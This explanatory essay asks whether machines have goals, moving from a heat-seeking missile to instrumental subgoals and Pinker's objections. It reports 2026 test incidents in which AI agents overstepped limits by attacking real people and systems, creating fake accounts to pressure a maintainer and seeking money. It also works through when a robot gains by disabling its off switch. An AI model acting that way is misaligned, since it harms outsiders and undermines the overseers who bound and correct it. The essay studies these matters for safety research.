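They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible rules determined each move from the previous move and the contents of the next square. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 900 to one. The agent description was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because the triangle was unlikely to have got there by following a simple rule.

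The same comparison applies to the football and the dead swift. Orseau and colleagues note that a falling stone might "want" to reach the ground, but that this doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, since "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The case for saying the missile has a goal is only slightly stronger, because its steering rule is short too, though using the goal is still the quicker way to predict its flight.

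*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with chance instead of with a mechanical rule. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The mouse also scores 0 for any goal its choices can't affect.

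Comparing with chance doesn't rule out the light ray. If we counted the point where the ray enters the water as a choice, the ray would choose the fastest point every time and get the top score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their measure covers behaviour under only one set of conditions. They suggest that changing the conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones. Moving the target is a simple way to change the conditions.

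The earlier paper *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe stops the flow, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. Even a thermostat isn't an agent on its own. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

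The missile would fail in the same way. If a mechanic crossed the wires to its fins, it would steer away from the heat and never learn to compensate. It does have a goal, since it can chase a plane, but that goal depends on engineers having connected everything correctly.

### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

Later work has made researchers less confident that goals are a plain fact about a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that one can interpret every system as having goals and beliefs within its mathematical framework, though the interpretation may be trivial. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One could say that 20 degrees is its goal, or even that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. The paper concludes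 that picking out the meaningful goals requires some further principle, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They replace the mouse's cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. Every route is then as good as any other, so random wandering looks the same as pursuit. They also ask how precisely to state a goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the two goals often lead to the same shots. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behaviour can also mislead because a system may fail for lack of ability rather than lack of a goal. It therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination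 of the system's internals.

These are serious problems for anyone who wants a universal scale of goal-directedness, but they matter less to the pilot, who only needs a description that predicts how the missile will respond to a turn or a flare. "Its goal is to be a missile" doesn't predict that. The broken thermostat is just as easy to tell from a working one, by turning the dial to 18 degrees and seeing whether anything changes.

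## AI agents: is a missile's kind of goal enough for the risk?

Someone can accept that the missile has a goal in the narrow sense, that it corrects its course, and that the pilot has no reason to ask how it feels. They may still not worry about superintelligence, because a missile is so limited. It only chases heat, and only for a short time. It makes no plans, and if the air force could shut it down in flight, it would do nothing to prevent that.

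The machines in Bostrom's and Russell's warnings plan across many kinds of problems, gather resources and keep people from switching them off. A critic can say that Tegmark shows machines have goals like the missile's, then uses the word "goal" for something far more ambitious. This is a better objection than Searle's because it doesn't depend on what counts as a real motive.

### From a goal to subgoals

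Tegmark gets from one kind of goal to the other with an argument that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published in 2008 and Bostrom developed further. Whatever a capable system's final goal is, some subgoals will help with it. Better hardware, better software, more resources and a more accurate picture of the world help with most tasks. Staying in operation helps too, because a shut-down system usually achieves nothing.

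Tegmark's example is a robot whose only goal is to bring sheep into a barn before a wolf eats them. That goal gives it a reason to avoid a bomb on the field, because it can't rescue any more sheep if it is blown up. It also has a reason to explore, because there is a shorter path to find, and to pick up a potion that makes it faster and a gun that can shoot the wolf. The robot has these reasons even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for weapons.

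A made-up example shows when the same reasoning applies to an off switch. Suppose the robot can save *n* more sheep, there is a 30% chance that the farmer will switch it off before it starts, and disabling the switch takes as long as saving one sheep. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect to save 0.7*n* sheep. If it disables the switch, it saves *n* − 1. Disabling the switch is better when 0.3*n* is greater than 1, so when there are at least four sheep left to save. The case for resisting shutdown therefore gets stronger as the remaining task gets bigger, and a missile with five seconds to go has almost nothing to gain from it.

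The calculation also depends on things the missile lacks. The robot has to know that the switch exists and what it does, it has to choose actions by comparing their results, and its score has to give no weight to what the farmer wants. Designers might change that last condition. Tegmark describes an approach in which a machine tries to satisfy its owner's preferences while being unsure what they are. Such a machine should accept being switched off, since the owner's decision is evidence that it has misunderstood them. He also mentions work on "corrigibility", which aims at machines that don't mind people shutting them down and changing their goals.

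Tegmark doubts one part of the argument. Omohundro expected a system to protect its final goal from change, but Tegmark argues that a system that keeps improving its picture of the world may discover that the goal makes no sense. He gives the example of an AI told to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven, which then finds out that there are no souls. This possibility makes it harder to predict what such a machine would do, but gives little reason to expect it to stay friendly.

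### Pinker: intelligence without ambition

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks these fears confuse intelligence with motivation. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. Humans tend to want to dominate their rivals because they evolved by natural selection, which is a competition. An engineer who builds an intelligent machine doesn't have to include that desire.

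Tegmark's missile example is no argument against Pinker, because Pinker already agrees with him about it. Pinker explains purpose as feedback and credits Wiener with the idea. He is also right that you can't tell what a system will pursue from its intelligence alone. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which Tegmark finds quite reasonable, similarly holds that a system's final goals can be independent of its intelligence.

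The subgoal argument avoids Pinker's objection because it doesn't require a desire to dominate. The sheep robot picks up the gun because of the wolf. Tegmark addresses the objection directly. He asks whether self-preservation and greed for resources are "alpha-male" traits that only evolution produces, and answers with the robot example.

Pinker also replies to this version, calling stories about machines that pursue a goal too literally self-refuting. They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand what people meant. He adds that without human cooperation, the AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". The events of 2026 bear on all of these claims about how people and machines will behave.

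### Kinds and degrees

Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, who both work on AI safety, take the risk more seriously than Pinker does, but they also doubt that saying a system has a "goal" is enough to establish it. In a 2018 essay, *Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal-Directed Behavior*, Shah pointed out that any behaviour, even a robot's endless twitching, maximises something. So we can't conclude from a mathematical proof that a rational system maximises some quantity that it will plan, gather resources or resist shutdown. That conclusion requires a further assumption about what kind of system people build, and they might build another kind.

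Ngo broke the idea into parts in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). The traits he lists are awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, caring about effects that are large or far off, acting as a unified whole, and adapting plans flexibly. A system can have more or less of each. This is a more useful way to talk about the missile than arguing over whether it "really" has a goal, because one can say exactly what it is missing:

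| | Heat-seeking missile | Chess engine | AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexibility** | Follows heat wherever it moves | Handles any legal position | Writes code, uses websites and contacts people |
| **Planning** | None | Looks many moves ahead | Makes and revises plans over many hours |
| **Subgoals** | None | Wins a piece in order to win the game | Seeks accounts or money if the task seems to need them |
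| **Off switch** | Outside anything it can sense | Not on the board | Something it can read and reason about |

A chess engine falls between a missile and an AI agent. It plans far better than any human player, and it protects its king, which is a sort of self-preservation. But it doesn't try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it considers only chess moves and so pursues subgoals only on the board. An AI agent has no such limit, or at least a much less definite one.

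Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a machine can act as if it wants something without feeling any desire. They expect training to produce this behavior, because rewarding a system for succeeding at hard tasks also rewards whatever makes it keep going through obstacles. One of their examples is a 2024 security test in which the target computer had failed to start. OpenAI's model o1 found a way to start it and got the hidden data that way.

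This answers anyone who thinks that wanting requires feeling, but it doesn't answer Shah. He can agree that a system acts as if it wants things and still ask whether it does so throughout a task or across different tasks, and whether it pursues anything that nobody asked for. Answering those questions takes experiments.

### Do language models try hard?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether models use the abilities they have. This separates lack of effort from lack of ability. Their score is

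**(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)**

Suppose random choices would give towers averaging 15 cm, and a model using its full ability would reach 17 cm. If the model actually reaches 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 on simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error, so a careful builder would measure several times and take the average. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task, and used the result to work out how well it should do on the tower.

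Most models fell short of full effort, and every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. The ranking of the models stayed about the same from task to task, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model.

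A missile would presumably score close to 1 on this scale, because it always uses its full capacity to chase its target. The models of early 2025 could do a far wider range of things than a missile but pursued their goals less steadily, so a high score alone doesn't make a system dangerous. The experiment also covers only goals that people put in the prompt, not goals that a model might have picked up in training.

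*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* bears more directly on the question of subgoals. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved around a small grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Then the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

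The prompt explained what keys and doors were for, so fetching the key took little ingenuity. The useless key is more interesting. The model may have acquired a small goal of its own, or it may have been following a habit because keys in games usually matter, and the two look the same from the outside.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

By the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models on a cybersecurity exercise that requires a model to find a hidden piece of data, the "flag", on a practice network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs with several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to its model Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs. In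 the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) notes that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Claude models had also entered real systems during tests run for Anthropic itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents across seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It used what it gained from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

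The steps before that are the clearest example of subgoals in either investigation. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an account. The account needed an email address, the address needed a phone number, and the phone number cost money, so the model looked for money. When that failed, it found another way to get an email address. These are subgoals like the sheep robot's picking up the potion, but Mythos 5 pursued them on the real internet. This is also evidence against Pinker's brain-in-a-vat argument. Tegmark wrote that a machine with an internet connection could pay or manipulate people to act for it, and the two incidents include an attempt at each.

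Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the people and systems it attacked were simulated. If it had simply been wrong about that, the episode would show a mistaken belief, and Pinker could say that smarter machines will make fewer mistakes.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this. They went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that it was relying on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let it continue in a simulation. They separately asked it whether the attack would hurt anyone. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with as many as 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section that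 said not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

So the model could give the right answer when asked and still act against it while working on the task. This counts against Pinker's claim that a brilliant machine wouldn't make such elementary blunders, because lack of understanding wasn't the main cause. The test helped distinguish between two descriptions of Mythos 5's goal, roughly as a flare does for a missile. "It wants the flag, but only from systems it may attack" and "it wants the flag" had predicted the same behaviour as long as the permitted route worked. Once their predictions differed, the second was usually more accurate.

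Not every model failed this way. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. Anthropic found that it became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real. It usually carried on in reruns, though, so stopping may have been luck.

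Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. When Mythos 5 held back, it did so mostly because of practical obstacles, while Claude Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of bounds. Models that hold back for such different reasons can behave very differently once the obstacles are gone.

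These numbers may not show how the models would behave outside the tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. The newer Claude models often suspected an alignment test and may have behaved better because of it. All the models were doing hacking exercises with some of their usual safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour they showed is unlikely in ordinary use.

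Pinker's other assumption, that people would test a powerful system before trusting it, also held up poorly. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before release, but its tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Nobody decided to give the models control of anything outside the exercise; in Anthropic's own incidents, somebody had set up the network wrongly.

### Whose goals were they?

People gave the models their final goal, which was to find the flag. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the task, worked together or tried to evade oversight. In some runs a model tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it had been unable to abort its task, which is nearly the opposite of trying to preserve itself. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise think that Mythos 5's skewed reasoning served to complete its task, though they say this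 is hard to establish.

Nobody had assigned the model its subgoals. No one at AISI or Anthropic wanted a stranger's software project attacked, and the model worked towards that anyway, trying new routes when old ones failed. The case doesn't show a machine turning against people, but Searle needed to rule out cases like it, in which people supply the final goal, the machine chooses harmful means, and no malice is needed. Neither the missile nor Knight Capital's trading software is an example of this.

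This behavior is still a long way from superintelligence. The models pursued one exercise for a day or so and stopped when it ended. The incidents show that an assigned goal can lead to harmful subgoals that nobody assigned, including a search for money. They don't show resistance to shutdown or a goal that carries over from one task to the next, and the most alarming forecasts depend on both.

### Would consciousness change the risk?

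The researchers in both investigations looked at what the models did, read their written reasoning, reran them with altered evidence and, at Anthropic, examined activity inside the networks. They didn't have to settle whether Claude is conscious, and the software maintainer would have had the same problem either way. To this extent, the incidents support Tegmark's statement, on the myths page, that consciousness is irrelevant to AI risk.

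But the investigators did need to talk about beliefs, or at least states that work like them, which a missile doesn't have. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Its later evidence included reruns in which making it more obvious that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, until the signs were unambiguous and it stopped. We can ask whether a model's stated belief guides its actions without asking whether having that belief feels like anything.

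Consciousness could still matter indirectly. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen agrees with Tegmark that intelligence directly affects how great a threat an AI poses and consciousness doesn't. But he allows that some abilities might require consciousness, which could make a conscious machine more dangerous. He also allows that consciousness might help align a machine with people, perhaps by making empathy possible, which could make the machine safer.

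If consciousness gives a machine extra ability or empathy, calling it "irrelevant" to the risk is too strong. An engineer deciding what to build would have to consider it as one of the causes of the machine's behaviour, although a person under attack could still ignore it, since its effects would show up in what the machine does. Nobody has shown that consciousness has either effect, however, and a developer who wants to know whether a system is dangerous can test its abilities and conduct directly.

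A more immediate complication is that people who think a machine may suffer have a reason to hesitate before switching it off, and the delay could allow more harm if the machine is already causing it. Tegmark asks whether it should be illegal to terminate computer programs that turn out to be conscious, and he thinks finding out which systems are conscious is crucial for ethics. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) suggests asking instead about valence, roughly whether a system's states are good or bad for it, as a more manageable question. Whichever question people ask, their hesitation comes from what they believe about the machine, and they could believe it may suffer even if it feels nothing.
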